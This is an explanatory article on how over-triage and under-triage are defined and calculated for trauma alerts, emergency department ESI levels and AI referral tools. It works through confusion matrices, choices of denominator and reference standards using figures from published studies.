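# Over-triage and under-triage in AI clinical referral systems, and how to score them

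## What over-triage and under-triage mean

Triage is the sorting of patients by how soon they should receive care, and at what level. An ambulance crew triages when it chooses between the nearest hospital and a trauma centre, which keeps a specialist team for severe injuries. A nurse triages patients as they arrive at an emergency department. Software now does it too, using vital signs, an X-ray or a patient's typed description of symptoms. Triage is needed when demand for care exceeds capacity. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) describes this as common in emergency departments.

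A referral is a decision to send a patient to a particular service or specialty. *Experiences of Birth Attendants on Upward Obstetric Emergency Referrals* quotes the World Health Organization's definition, in which a health worker who lacks the drugs, equipment or skills to manage a case seeks help from a better or differently resourced facility at the same level of the health system or a higher one. Triage sets the patient's priority, and many automated systems give both that priority and a referral destination in one answer.

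Over-triage means assigning a patient more urgent or extensive care than they needed, and under-triage means assigning less urgent or extensive care than they needed. To decide what a patient needed, whoever scores a system must choose a reference standard, which is the judgement or outcome that counts as the right answer. *Calculating trauma triage precision* (Lossius, Rehn and colleagues, 2012) explains that the standard for injured patients is usually a definition of "major trauma", often a threshold on a score that staff calculate from the patient's worst injuries. For emergency visits, Hinson and colleagues used the urgency level that the treating physician entered at the end of the visit, knowing what care the patient had received and what had happened. Both standards use facts that nobody had at triage, so a decision can be sensible given the information available and still count as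 an error.

Under-triage harms the patient who waits or goes to the wrong place. Someone whose heart attack is mistaken for indigestion loses time when treatment works best, and Larsson, Berg and colleagues (2021), in *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage*, link under-triage of badly injured people to higher mortality. Over-triage largely harms others. When a trauma team treats a patient with minor injuries, it adds to costs and crowding and leaves fewer resources for sicker patients. Over-triage may also harm the patient directly. According to Hinson and colleagues, triage level influences what resources physicians use and whom they admit, so a level that is too high can lead to needless tests or a needless night in hospital. People whom a tool has sent to hospital unnecessarily may also stop following its advice. How the two harms compare is disputed.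 *CPGPrompt* (2026), a paper on turning clinical guidelines into instructions for language models, treats a missed patient as potentially the worse error, because a patient with an unneeded referral still meets a clinician who can correct the mistake. Hinson and colleagues call the effects of over-triage indirect but "equally harmful". Any single score that combines the two errors needs a figure for how many times worse a missed case is than an unneeded referral.

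### Three kinds of output

The simplest output is a yes or no answer to a question such as whether to call the trauma team or refer the patient. That answer is often based on a probability. Larsson and colleagues trained models to use blood pressure, breathing rate, level of consciousness and age to estimate how likely an injured person was to have major injuries, then chose a cut-off above which the answer was yes. Over-triage is a yes for a patient who did not need the higher level of care, and under-triage is a no for a patient who did.

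Other systems assign one level on an urgency scale. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which many emergency departments use, runs from 1, the most urgent, to 5, so a higher number means lower priority. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, use four levels suited to advice for the public: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Any answer more urgent than the correct level is over-triage, and any answer less urgent is under-triage. A confusion matrix, which counts each pairing of the correct level with the assigned level, shows the direction and the size of every error. On the four-level scale its cells have these meanings:

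| Correct level | Assigned: home | Assigned: weeks | Assigned: 24–48 hours | Assigned: emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | correct | over by 1 | over by 2 | over by 3 |
| Weeks | under by 1 | correct | over by 1 | over by 2 |
| 24–48 hours | under by 2 | under by 1 | correct | over by 1 |
| Emergency | under by 3 | under by 2 | under by 1 | correct |

A patient whose correct level is "home" cannot be under-triaged, and one whose correct level is "emergency" cannot be over-triaged. If a test consists mostly of emergencies, even a very cautious system can therefore over-triage only a minority of cases.

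The size of an error matters because a patient placed one level too low may wait a little longer, while a patient placed three levels too low stays at home with an emergency. *ELICITED* (2026), a benchmark for triage by conversation, therefore reports how often a model under-triages by at least one level, at least two levels, and so on. It uses the term "severe under-triage" only when the model assigns ESI 4 or 5 and the record has 1 or 2. The consequences of an error also depend on which levels are involved. Hinson and colleagues merged the five ESI levels into three tiers because patients at levels 4 and 5 go to the same fast-track area, so a mistake between those levels changes little. By contrast, a patient at level 3 often waits hours for care that a patient at level 2 gets at once. *Validation of the Gothenburg obstetric triage system* reduces five colours to two groups, urgent (red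 and orange) and non-urgent (yellow, green and blue). Each merger removes errors within the merged levels from the count, and a scale with only two groups cannot show how large an error is.

Some cases have no single correct level. The physicians who labelled cases for Linzmayer and colleagues could endorse two adjacent levels when both were defensible, making the case a boundary case. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) uses a matching definition of error: an answer is under-triage only if it is less urgent than every acceptable level, and over-triage only if it is more urgent than all of them.

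A system may instead return a set of referrals for one patient, known as a multi-label output. In *Dental-TriageBench* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a model reads the patient's complaint and an X-ray of the whole jaw, then answers yes or no to each of 22 labels for treatments and referral destinations. Over-triage and under-triage then apply to each referral separately. A needed referral that is missing from the set is an omission, which is under-triage for that service. A referral that is not in the reference standard is an unneeded referral, which is over-triage. The number of errors depends on how specific the labels are. *Dental-TriageBench* also groups its 22 labels into eight domains. If a patient needs one treatment and the model selects another from the same domain instead, scoring by label counts an omission and an unneeded referral, while scoring by domain counts no error.

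Real systems combine these forms. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that give the clinician an ESI level and the patient a separate recommendation, so each part can be wrong by itself. The system in *CPGPrompt* decides whether to refer and then picks one of several pathways. If it refers a patient who needed referral but picks the wrong pathway, its answer is still correct on a yes-or-no score. If the two pathways are equally urgent and equally extensive, the mistake is neither over-triage nor under-triage. When the answer is scored as a set of referrals, it contains one omission (the right pathway) and one unneeded referral (the wrong pathway).

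### The two-by-two table and its error rates

Evaluators can reduce any of these outputs to a two-by-two confusion matrix by determining whether each patient needed the higher level of care and whether the system assigned it. For an urgency scale, they first need to choose a cut-off, such as "emergency department now" versus everything else. If the system outputs a set of referrals, they make a separate table for each service.

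| | Needed higher care | Did not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sent to higher care** | a | b (over-triage) | a + b |
| **Not sent** | c (under-triage) | d | c + d |
| **Total** | a + c | b + d | n |

Four standard measures of a diagnostic test can be calculated from this table. Sensitivity, a/(a + c), is the share of patients needing higher care whom the system sent there. Specificity, d/(b + d), is the share of patients not needing higher care whom the system did not send. The positive predictive value, a/(a + b), is the share of patients sent who needed higher care. The negative predictive value, d/(c + d), is the share of patients not sent who did not need it.

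The numerator is always c for an under-triage rate and b for an over-triage rate, but authors use different denominators. A rate by need divides c by the number of patients who needed the higher care, or b by the number who did not. A rate by decision divides c by the number of patients the system did not send to higher care, or b by the number it did. Other authors divide by all cases.

| Error rate | Formula | The question in words |
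|---|---|---|
| Under-triage by need | c/(a + c), or 1 − sensitivity | Of the patients who needed higher care, what share did not get it? |
| Under-triage by decision | c/(c + d), or 1 − negative predictive value | Of the patients not sent, what share needed to go? |
| Under-triage, share of all cases | c/n | Of all patients, what share needed higher care and did not get it? |
| Over-triage by need | b/(b + d), or 1 − specificity | Of the patients who did not need higher care, what share went there anyway? |
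| Over-triage by decision | b/(a + b), or 1 − positive predictive value | Of the patients sent, what share had no need? |
| Over-triage, share of all cases | b/n | Of all patients, what share went to higher care without need? |

The same counts can produce very different error rates, depending on the denominator. Matsubara, Sada and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the appropriateness of helicopter emergency medical services for non-traumatic emergencies*, give the four counts for requests for a rescue helicopter in rural Japan: a = 7, b = 56, c = 248 and d = 2,001. Dividing by the total for each decision, they report 11.0% under-triage and 88.9% over-triage. Dividing by the total for each level of need gives 97.3% under-triage, since 248 of the 255 patients who met the criteria for a helicopter did not get one at the first request, and 2.7% over-triage. As shares of all 2,312 cases, the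 rates are 10.7% and 2.4%. A reader who saw only the 11.0% might wrongly conclude that the service finds most of the patients who qualify.

Much of the difference comes from how common the need is. Under-triage as a share of all cases equals under-triage by need multiplied by the proportion of patients who need the higher care. Suppose a system misses 20% of emergencies and wrongly sends 10% of everyone else to hospital. If 500 of 1,000 patients are emergencies, it misses 100 (10% of all cases) and sends 450 people to hospital, 50 of whom had no need to go, an over-triage rate by decision of 11%. If only 50 of the 1,000 are emergencies, it misses 10 (1% of all cases) and sends 135, 95 of whom had no need to go, a rate of 70%. The rates by need are the same in both groups, which makes them the better guide to how a system sorts patients, though they too shift if one group's emergencies are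 harder to recognise. Rates by decision are closer to what a hospital sees on arrival.

All these conventions are in use. Larsson and colleagues calculate both errors by need. Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021) calculates under-triage the same way, giving the example of five missed patients among 100 who met a hospital's criteria for calling its trauma team. Hinson and colleagues, Linzmayer and colleagues, and Heerschap and colleagues all report errors as shares of all cases, which is convenient because correct answers, over-triage and under-triage then add up to 100%.

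Trauma researchers often mix denominators, measuring under-triage by need but over-triage by decision. Lossius and colleagues do this, as does *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan*. Rehn, Eken and colleagues (2009) explain why in *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*. Measuring over-triage by need requires a count of all the patients with minor injuries who came in without a trauma team. That group is large and ill-defined, staff seldom consider its members for a trauma team, and its size would dominate the result. This is a fair practical reason, but the two percentages then describe different groups of patients, so they cannot be added or subtracted. Mixing denominators also means that the well-known American targets for trauma care, at most 5% under-triage and less than 35% over-triage, have no fixed meaning unless the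 denominators are stated.

### How both errors can occur together

Most systems over-triage some patients and under-triage others. A system with a yes-or-no output can't make both errors on the same patient, but its cut-off affects how many of each it makes. Lowering the cut-off changes some answers from no to yes, which can only reduce the number of under-triaged patients (c) and increase the number of over-triaged patients (b). Larsson and colleagues set their cut-off to keep under-triage at 5% or less, where the model allowed it, with as little over-triage as possible. Either rate alone shows little about how well a system performs, since a system that sends everyone to hospital has no under-triage.

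One patient can suffer both errors when the correct answer has more than one part. Suppose a 55-year-old woman with diabetes tells a clinic's online assistant that urinating has burned since yesterday and that her vision has blurred over several months. By the reference standard, she needs to see a family doctor within two days for a probable urinary infection and an eye clinic within a few weeks. The assistant refers her promptly to a family doctor and to a kidney specialist. The kidney appointment is an unneeded referral, and the missing eye appointment is an omission. She needed two referrals and got two, so counting referrals would not reveal either error. The errors also don't cancel out, because seeing a kidney specialist does nothing for her eyes.

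Suppose instead that the assistant deals correctly with her sight but, for the infection, books her into a hospital urology clinic whose first free appointment is in six weeks. The destination is over-triage, because she did not need a hospital specialist, and the timing is under-triage, because six weeks is far too late. A scale that combines place and time into one level cannot record both errors. On the four levels that Linzmayer and colleagues use, the booking would most naturally count as "see a doctor within weeks". The correct answer was 24 to 48 hours, so the booking would be scored as under-triage by one level, and the excessive destination would not be recorded. To catch both errors, an evaluator has to score the destination and the timing separately.

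## Trauma centres: one group of patients, very different error rates

The terms over-triage and under-triage are best established in trauma care, where hospitals use them to judge decisions about which injured patients get a full trauma team. The ambulance crew describes the patient by phone or radio, and a senior nurse at the hospital usually decides whom to call. Many hospitals have two levels of alert. A full activation brings the whole team, with an operating theatre and a scanner on standby, while a limited activation brings a smaller group. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), the manual for verifying American trauma centres, lists eight criteria that must trigger a full activation. They include blood pressure below 90, a gunshot wound to the neck, chest or abdomen, and the emergency physician's own discretion.

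Hospitals usually use the Injury Severity Score (ISS) to decide afterwards whether the patient needed the team. Trained coders read the records and grade each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). They square the worst grade in each of the three worst-affected body regions and add the squares. By convention, a score above 15 means severe injury. A chest injury of grade 3, a leg injury of grade 2 and a facial cut of grade 1 give 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. A single head injury of grade 4 gives 16.

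The Cribari matrix, named after the American surgeon Chris Cribari, is a grid that sorts patients by level of alert and by whether their ISS was above 15. It gives two error rates, both by decision. The over-triage rate is the share of full activations that went to patients scoring 15 or less. The under-triage rate is the share of patients without a full activation, whether they had a limited alert or none, who scored above 15.

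The 2014 edition of the American College of Surgeons' manual is the usual source for the matrix and its targets of under-triage below 5% and over-triage of at most 25 to 35%, though some authors give the over-triage target as 35 to 50%. The current edition, released in March 2022 and revised in July 2025, has no such numbers in its standard on performance review. It tells centres to include "over and under triage rates" among the items they review. In its *VRC 2022 Standards Q&As*, the college tells centres to use the 2022 edition alone, rather than older requirements such as those on under-triage, and to flag both kinds of error for review. It still uses the 2014 criteria for Level IV centres, which the new edition does not cover. The Pennsylvania Trauma Systems Foundation (2026), which accredits that state's trauma centres, names the 2022 standards as the most recent. The 5% target is therefore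 a research convention taken from an older edition, and a developer should not present it as a current requirement for Level I to III centres.

### The TRAUMALERT counts

*A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team activation criteria* (Linder, Holmberg and colleagues, 2019), known as the TRAUMALERT study, compared two sets of rules for calling the trauma team at five Swedish hospitals serving 1.2 million people. Under the former criteria, the hospitals registered 1,187 patients. They made 150 full activations, 43 for patients with severe injuries and 107 for patients without. Of the 1,037 patients who had no full activation, 50 were severely injured and 987 were not.

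| | ISS above 15 | ISS 15 or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full activation** | 43 | 107 | 150 |
| **Limited or no activation** | 50 | 987 | 1,037 |
| **Total** | 93 | 1,094 | 1,187 |

These counts give four error rates:

| | By decision | By need |
|---|---|---|
| **Under-triage** | 50/1,037 = 4.8% | 50/93 = 53.8% |
| **Over-triage** | 107/150 = 71.3% | 107/1,094 = 9.8% |

When error rates are calculated by triage decision, the hospitals met the 5% target but called the full team far too often. When they are calculated by patient need, the hospitals failed to call the full team for more than half of the severely injured and rarely called it for anyone else. A manager would want fewer full activations after seeing only the first column, but more after seeing only the second.

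The new criteria dropped many of the rules that triggered a limited alert based only on how an accident happened. Limited alerts fell from 988 to 531, while full activations barely changed, from 150 to 144. Under-triage by decision rose from 4.8% to 7.1% (39 of 551), and under-triage by need fell from 53.8% to 49.4% (39 of 79). Neither change was statistically significant. When Linder and colleagues left out one hospital that had also changed who made the triage decision, under-triage by need rose from 53.7% to 67.6%. The study therefore can't show whether the new rules made the hospitals better or worse at finding severely injured patients.

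Under-triage by decision rose because of how the Swedish trauma registry selects patients. It includes every patient for whom a hospital raised an alert, but patients without an alert only if they were severely injured. Once hospitals stopped raising limited alerts for patients with minor injuries, those patients no longer appeared in the table. The number in the bottom row who correctly received no full-team call fell from 987 to 512, which shrank the denominator for under-triage by decision. Over-triage by need also rose, from 9.8% to 16.9% (104 of 616), although the hospitals called the full team for three fewer patients without severe injury. Only under-triage by need and over-triage by decision exclude the group that shrank, which is another reason for the mixed pair of denominators that many trauma researchers use.

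Holmberg, Mani and colleagues (2022), in *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, studied 626 patients registered in 2018 at six hospitals in the same part of Sweden. Under-triage was 11.2% by decision (47 of 421) and 28.8% by need (47 of 163), compared with 7.1% and 49.4% in the new-criteria period of TRAUMALERT. Holmberg and colleagues consider the rate by need perhaps the more appropriate comparison and conclude that under-triage fell. But the comparison is only approximate, because they judged patients by the alert that the criteria called for and measured severity with the New Injury Severity Score (NISS). This variant adds the squares of the three worst injury grades wherever the injuries are, so two grade 3 injuries to the chest score 18 instead of 9.

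### Why rates by decision move with the share of severe cases

Let p be the share of patients with severe injuries, Se the sensitivity of triage and Sp its specificity. Then:

Under-triage by decision = p(1 − Se) / [p(1 − Se) + (1 − p)Sp]

Over-triage by decision = (1 − p)(1 − Sp) / [(1 − p)(1 − Sp) + p × Se]

Under TRAUMALERT's former criteria, 7.8% of patients had severe injuries, sensitivity was 46.2% and specificity was 90.2%. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but only 2% of patients had severe injuries, under-triage by decision would be 1.2% and over-triage 91.2%. If 40% had severe injuries, under-triage would be 28.4% and over-triage 24.1%. The hospital would meet only the under-triage target in the first case and only the over-triage target in the second, with no change in how accurately staff sorted patients with or without severe injuries.

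A hospital that never calls the full team has an under-triage rate by need of 100%, but its under-triage rate by decision equals p. Any hospital where fewer than 5% of registered patients have severe injuries could therefore meet the under-triage target this way. A hospital can also lower its rate by decision by raising limited alerts for more uninjured people. With 500 more of these alerts, TRAUMALERT's 4.8% would have been 3.3%, and the same 50 severely injured patients would still have had no full team.

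Published studies cover a very wide range of p. *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* (Dunham, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,076 admissions to a trauma centre in Ohio. Admitted patients are sicker on average than all patients who arrive, and 27% of those in the study had severe injuries. *A regional trauma system to optimize the pre-hospital triage of trauma patients* (Bouzat, Ageron and colleagues, 2015) studied a different decision, the choice of hospital in the French Alps, for patients who emergency physicians already suspected were severely injured. At the low end of the range, *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a score based on blood pressure, heart rate and consciousness in 333,995 injured Korean children, and counted only the 240 who died in hospital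 as needing higher care.

| Study | Share needing higher care | Under-triage by need | Under-triage by decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 0.07% | 9.2% | about 0.01% |
| Linder and colleagues, former criteria | 7.8% | 53.8% | 4.8% |
| Holmberg and colleagues | 26% | 28.8% | 11.2% |
| Dunham and colleagues | 27% | 64.2% | 21.7% |
| Bouzat and colleagues, patients graded at the scene | 46% | 17.6% | 39% |

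The French system had the second-lowest under-triage by need and the highest by decision. The matrix makes under-triage look small, which is the usual complaint about it, only where severe injury is uncommon. In the Korean data, the score missed about 22 of the 240 children who died. That is one death in roughly 10,000 children below the alarm level, so under-triage by decision is far below the 5% target, while over-triage by decision is 99.8%.

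### Peng and Xiang's objection, and the case for the matrix

Peng and Xiang raised the problem in a 2016 paper whose title asks whether trauma researchers are "using the wrong formulas". The later studies that cite them also explain that the matrix's under-triage rate depends on the number of patients without a full activation, which a hospital can change without identifying any additional severely injured patients. The remedy is to divide by the number of severely injured patients instead.

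The papers that adopt this remedy do not all calculate over-triage the same way. Choi and colleagues cite Peng and Xiang for calculating both errors by need. A German study from 2018, *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, also cites them, but reports over-triage by decision (76.3% of 1,378 team activations) and under-triage by need (19.7%, or 80 of 406). Readers therefore cannot tell which formula a paper used from the name "Peng method" alone.

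One practical argument for keeping the matrix is that a hospital can fill it in from its own registry, whereas calculating over-triage by need requires a count of patients with minor injuries. The Norwegian hospital in *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* treats about 3,400 such patients a year. The argument applies only to over-triage, because calculating under-triage by need doesn't require that count.

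The matrix also gives hospital staff a list of cases to review. The Washington State Department of Health describes the highlighted cells as "potentially" over- or under-triaged patients, which leaves the final judgement to someone who reads the file. The rate by decision helps with this review because it predicts how many patients without a full activation will turn out to have a severe injury. Trauma News, a trade publication, recommends using the matrix to track a single centre over time, with statistical tests to show whether a change in procedure has altered under-triage. This works only while the mix of registered patients stays the same, and TRAUMALERT shows how a change in procedure can alter that mix.

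Dunham and colleagues object to Peng and Xiang's remedy on clinical grounds. Of the 565 severely injured patients in Ohio, 202 had a full activation and 363 did not. In the first group, 30% had low blood pressure and 25% died in hospital, compared with 4% and 5.5% in the second. Dunham and colleagues consider it dubious to put such different patients into one denominator. But activation criteria select people with low blood pressure and reduced consciousness, so patients without an activation will look healthier even if triage is poor. The 363 patients are also the numerator of the matrix's rate. If many of them did not need a trauma team, then both 21.7% and 64.2% are too high, and the problem is using the ISS to define need.

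### Severity scores and emergency interventions as reference standards

The ISS measures how severe a patient's injuries are, which only partly indicates whether the patient would benefit from a full trauma team. An elderly person who falls at home and has one grade 4 head injury scores 16. In Ohio, 88% of the severely injured patients without any activation had fallen, and 63% were 70 or older. In TRAUMALERT, people aged 60 or over had nearly three times the odds of under-triage. Linder and colleagues note that many under-triaged older patients have a single life-threatening injury and may not always benefit from a full team. They may still need a brain scan and a neurosurgeon quickly, so a missed activation can be serious for some of these patients and harmless for others.

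Small changes in the definition of severe injury shift both error rates. Lossius and colleagues applied several definitions of major trauma to one group of patients, whose treatment was the same in every calculation. Replacing the ISS with the NISS, at the same cut-off, increased the number of major trauma patients from 470 to 585. Under-triage by need rose from 23.4% to 28.4%, and over-triage by decision fell from 66.9% to 61.5%. Across all the definitions, under-triage ranged from 12.9% to 28.4% and over-triage from 57.5% to 89.4%.

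Another measure of triage accuracy is whether the patient needed an emergency intervention. Holmberg and colleagues recorded certain procedures performed within 24 hours of admission, including opening the chest or abdomen, brain surgery, inserting a chest drain and major fracture surgery. Of the 102 patients classed as over-triaged by the NISS, 21 had one of these procedures. Many of them had stab or gunshot wounds, which can require immediate surgery without producing a high score. Of the 47 under-triaged patients, only 5 had one of the procedures. By this measure, some of the supposed over-triage was correct, and most of the supposed under-triage was less serious than the score implied.

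This standard has weaknesses. An early alert may influence a surgeon's decision to operate. Some fracture operations on the list can wait for hours, so they don't prove that the patient needed a team waiting on arrival. A patient may also benefit from rapid assessment that ends without any procedure. Death is a worse standard when used alone, because a child saved by emergency surgery would count as not having needed it.

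Several American groups now combine the two approaches and count patients as under-triaged only if they have both a high ISS and a need for intervention. Dunham and colleagues show how much such conditions change the rate. Among 1,031 patients whom trauma specialists saw without any activation, 21.1% had an ISS of 16 or more. Only 9.8% had both that score and a bad outcome, defined as death, at least two days in intensive care or more than five days in hospital, and just 1.5% had the score and died. For the French mountain region, Bouzat and colleagues adopted a local definition that counted severely injured patients in a small hospital as under-triaged only if they later needed a transfer or died there. Under-triage by need fell from 17.6% to 8.5%.

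### What a developer who quotes the 5% target must specify

The denominator matters most. With TRAUMALERT's patients, a triage model could miss 50 of the 93 severely injured people and still meet the target by decision, but to meet it by need it could miss no more than four. Larsson and colleagues, whose models use data from the same Swedish registry, aimed for 5% by need, a much harder target than the matrix's. Hospitals are far from meeting it. Dunham and colleagues pooled seven studies of trauma team activation and found that under-triage by need averaged 52.2%, ranging from 15.3% to 84.6%.

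The developer must also say which decision is being scored. Researchers have applied the 5% figure to calling a team, choosing a hospital and moving patients between hospitals. In *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients*, Hasler, Rauer and colleagues (2021) compared it with the 26% of patients in Swiss major trauma centres who had first gone to a regional hospital. That 26% leaves out anyone who never reached a major centre. Where there are two levels of alert, the developer has to say whether a limited alert counts as higher care. In Ohio, under-triage measured by need falls from 64.2% to 38.6% if it does.

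Under-triage also depends on whether staff follow the triage rules. In the German study, 72 of the 80 under-triaged patients had met at least one criterion for calling the team, but nobody called it. Had staff followed the protocol, under-triage would have been 2.0% instead of 19.7%. Like the protocol's 2.0%, the error rate a developer gets by testing a model on old records doesn't account for how often staff will act on its advice.

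A developer who claims a rate under 5% also needs to test enough severely injured patients. Even with no misses, the test must include at least 59 of them to rule out a true rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. At TRAUMALERT's share of severe cases, that requires about 750 patients in total, and every miss raises the number. The simplest way to report a result is to publish the four counts, the definition of severe injury and the rule for who entered the data set. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need and see whether the patients resemble their own.

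## Emergency departments: five urgency levels and the choice of reference standard

A trauma alert concerns a small group of patients, but an emergency department has to rank everyone who walks in by urgency. More than 70% of American departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which dates from 1998, according to *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). Emergency researchers have no standard measure, comparable to the ISS in trauma care, for deciding afterwards which level a patient should have had.

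### How nurses assign a level

The nurse works through three questions, as Hinson and colleagues phrase them: is the patient dying, should the patient wait, and how many resources will the patient require? A patient who needs a life-saving intervention immediately gets level 1. A patient who should not wait, such as one with a suspected heart attack, gets level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the department will use: two or more mean level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5.

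Resources include laboratory tests, X-rays, CT scans, electrocardiograms, intravenous fluids and injected medicines. Tablets, tetanus jabs, splints and crutches do not count. Resources are counted by type, so three blood tests are one resource, while a blood test and an X-ray are two. A patient with a twisted ankle who needs only an X-ray is level 4, even if she also needs crutches. A patient with abdominal pain who will need blood tests and a CT scan is level 3. A heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to consider a more urgent level.

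The top two levels thus measure urgency, while the other three mostly measure workload. A nurse who gives level 3 to a patient who needed level 4 has overestimated the number of tests, but not necessarily the danger. The questions also leave a lot to judgement, since the ESI, unlike some rival scales, has no list of complaints with a level for each. Hinson and colleagues cite studies in which agreement between users ranged from moderate to very high. In the United States, more than half of all visits receive level 3, so the index does little to separate the patients in the largest group.

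### Mistriage in 5.3 million visits

Sax and colleagues examined 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to the 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system that insures and treats its members. There were too many records to review by hand, so five emergency physicians and three nurses wrote rules for a computer to apply. They first ranked treatments. The top rank, immediate life-saving interventions, covered those given within an hour of arrival, including mechanical ventilation, transfusion and admission to intensive care or an operating theatre. A wider group, critical interventions, added life-saving steps after the first hour, certain emergency drugs and breathing support through a mask. The computer then used the rules to compare what happened to each patient with the urgency level the nurse had assigned.

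| Assigned level | Under-triage if the patient had | Over-triage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | fewer than two types of resource and no critical intervention |
| 2 | an immediate life-saving intervention | fewer than two types of resource |
| 3 | any critical intervention | fewer than two types of resource |
| 4 | two or more types of resource, any listed intervention, or admission | no resources |
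| 5 | any resource, any listed intervention, or admission | (not possible) |

In a check of 200 random records, clinicians who could not see the computer's classification agreed with it 96% of the time. Those clinicians had also written the rules, so the agreement mainly shows that the computer applied the rules as intended.

The rules allow more caution at level 2 than at level 3. A patient with chest pain who is assigned level 2, has an electrocardiogram and blood tests, and goes home with nothing wrong counts as correctly triaged, but a patient assigned level 3 who needed only an X-ray counts as over-triaged.

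By these rules, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of all visits and over-triaged 28.9%. But they had assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who went on to have a critical intervention, so under-triage by need at that cut-off was 34.1%, about ten times the rate for all visits. The gap is large mainly because critical interventions are rare. The study's sensitivity, specificity (83.4%) and patient counts at each level imply that about 3% of patients had one.

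The size of the errors matters too. Of the patients who had an immediate life-saving intervention, nurses under-triaged 60.9%, placing 46.8% at level 2, where patients still get priority, and 14.1% at levels 3 to 5. Sax and colleagues also defined a narrower category of "meaningful" mistriage. Its over-triage definition covers only patients at level 2 or 3 who used no resources before going home, which reduces over-triage from 28.9% of visits to 7.0%. The corresponding under-triage definition reduces under-triage from 3.3% to 1.1%.

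Some groups had more of both errors. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients and a 4.6% higher relative risk of over-triage. The increase in both suggests that nurses sorted Black patients less accurately, because if they had only been less willing to give these patients an urgent level, under-triage would have risen and over-triage would have fallen. An evaluator who compared only the average level assigned to each group could miss this difference in accuracy.

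Defining need by resource use can hide over-triage. Physicians may order more tests for a patient because the nurse assigned an urgent level, and those tests then make the level look correct. The true over-triage rate could therefore be higher than 28.9%. The rules also leave out pain, distress and confusion, which are legitimate reasons for a higher level but hard to extract from a database. The results apply to version 4 of the ESI. Version 5, released in 2023, has clearer instructions and material on bias.

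### What under-triage delays

An error matters most if it changes the patient's care. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rules to 5,929 patients from the same hospitals and years. Each had bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage), a tear in the wall of the body's main artery (aortic dissection) or the type of heart attack that doctors diagnose from an electrocardiogram. The rules classed 2,175 (36.7%) as under-triaged. The table gives typical times in minutes from arrival, adjusted for factors such as age, vital signs and other illnesses.

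| Condition | Step | Correct triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain haemorrhage | Order for a head scan | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| | Order for a blood-pressure drug | 85.0 | 118.3 |
| | Total time in the department | 142.6 | 150.3 |
| Aortic dissection | Order for a chest scan | 37.2 | 46.1 |
| | Order for a beta-blocker | 30.7 | 48.3 |
| | Total time in the department | 295 | 359 |
| Heart attack | Order for an electrocardiogram | under 5 | under 5 |

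The extra 64 minutes for aortic dissection is the most worrying result. Earlier studies estimated that 0.5% to 2% of patients with a tear near the heart die each hour after symptoms begin. The delays for brain haemorrhage are harder to interpret. An extra 2.4 minutes before a scan order may make no difference, the benefit of lowering blood pressure early is uncertain, and the difference in total time was not statistically significant. For heart attacks, under-triage caused no meaningful delay. Every hospital in the study had a protocol for nurses to obtain an electrocardiogram within minutes, so treatment depended little on the triage level. The harm from the same one-level error can therefore vary with the condition and the department's other safeguards.

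The heart attack result also shows how a reference standard based on treatment can go wrong. If a patient reached the catheterisation laboratory (where doctors reopen blocked arteries) within an hour, the study counted them as under-triaged unless the nurse had assigned level 1. Fast treatment could therefore make a level 2 patient count as under-triaged. Only about 1,240 patients in the whole study were at level 3 or below, so more than 900 of the 2,175 under-triaged patients must have been at level 2.

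The over-triage label was worse. Two physicians reviewed a sample of records and agreed with fewer than half of the over-triage labels. In a typical error, an ambulance crew had already diagnosed a heart attack, the nurse correctly assigned level 1, and the patient passed through the department so quickly that nobody there performed a critical intervention. The computer therefore labeled the patient as over-triaged. Sax and colleagues excluded all 118 patients with this label. Their study measured delay, but not whether under-triaged patients died or recovered less well.

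### Three reference standards

Researchers have three main ways to decide which urgency level a patient needed. They can ask experts to read the information available at triage and agree on a level. They can ask the treating physician to assign a level again at the end of the visit. Or they can use later events, such as emergency treatment, admission to intensive care or death.

Expert consensus is the fairest test of a triage decision, because the experts judge from the same information the nurse or the model had. But if a serious illness looks minor on arrival, the experts will probably call it minor too, and a system that makes the same mistake will score as correct. Experienced clinicians also disagree about ambiguous cases.

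Hinson and colleagues used the second method for 96,071 visits in a Brazilian cohort. Nurses and physicians applied the same ESI rules. On the study's three merged tiers, 17% of the nurses' decisions were wrong. Nurses over-triaged 8.7% of the patients they placed in the high tier, over-triaged 13.6% and under-triaged 5.8% of those they placed in the middle tier, and under-triaged 18.4% of those they placed in the low tier. These rates imply that nurses under-triaged about 8.8% of all visits and over-triaged about 8.3%.

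Hinson and colleagues compared the physicians' triage levels with what later happened to the patients. Under-triaged patients were more likely than correctly triaged patients in the same tier to be admitted, undergo emergency procedures or die, and over-triaged patients were less likely to have these outcomes. This supports the view that the physicians generally corrected levels in the right direction, but it doesn't show that each correction was right. Physicians who can see the nurse's original level may also be reluctant to change it, which would make triage look more accurate than it was.

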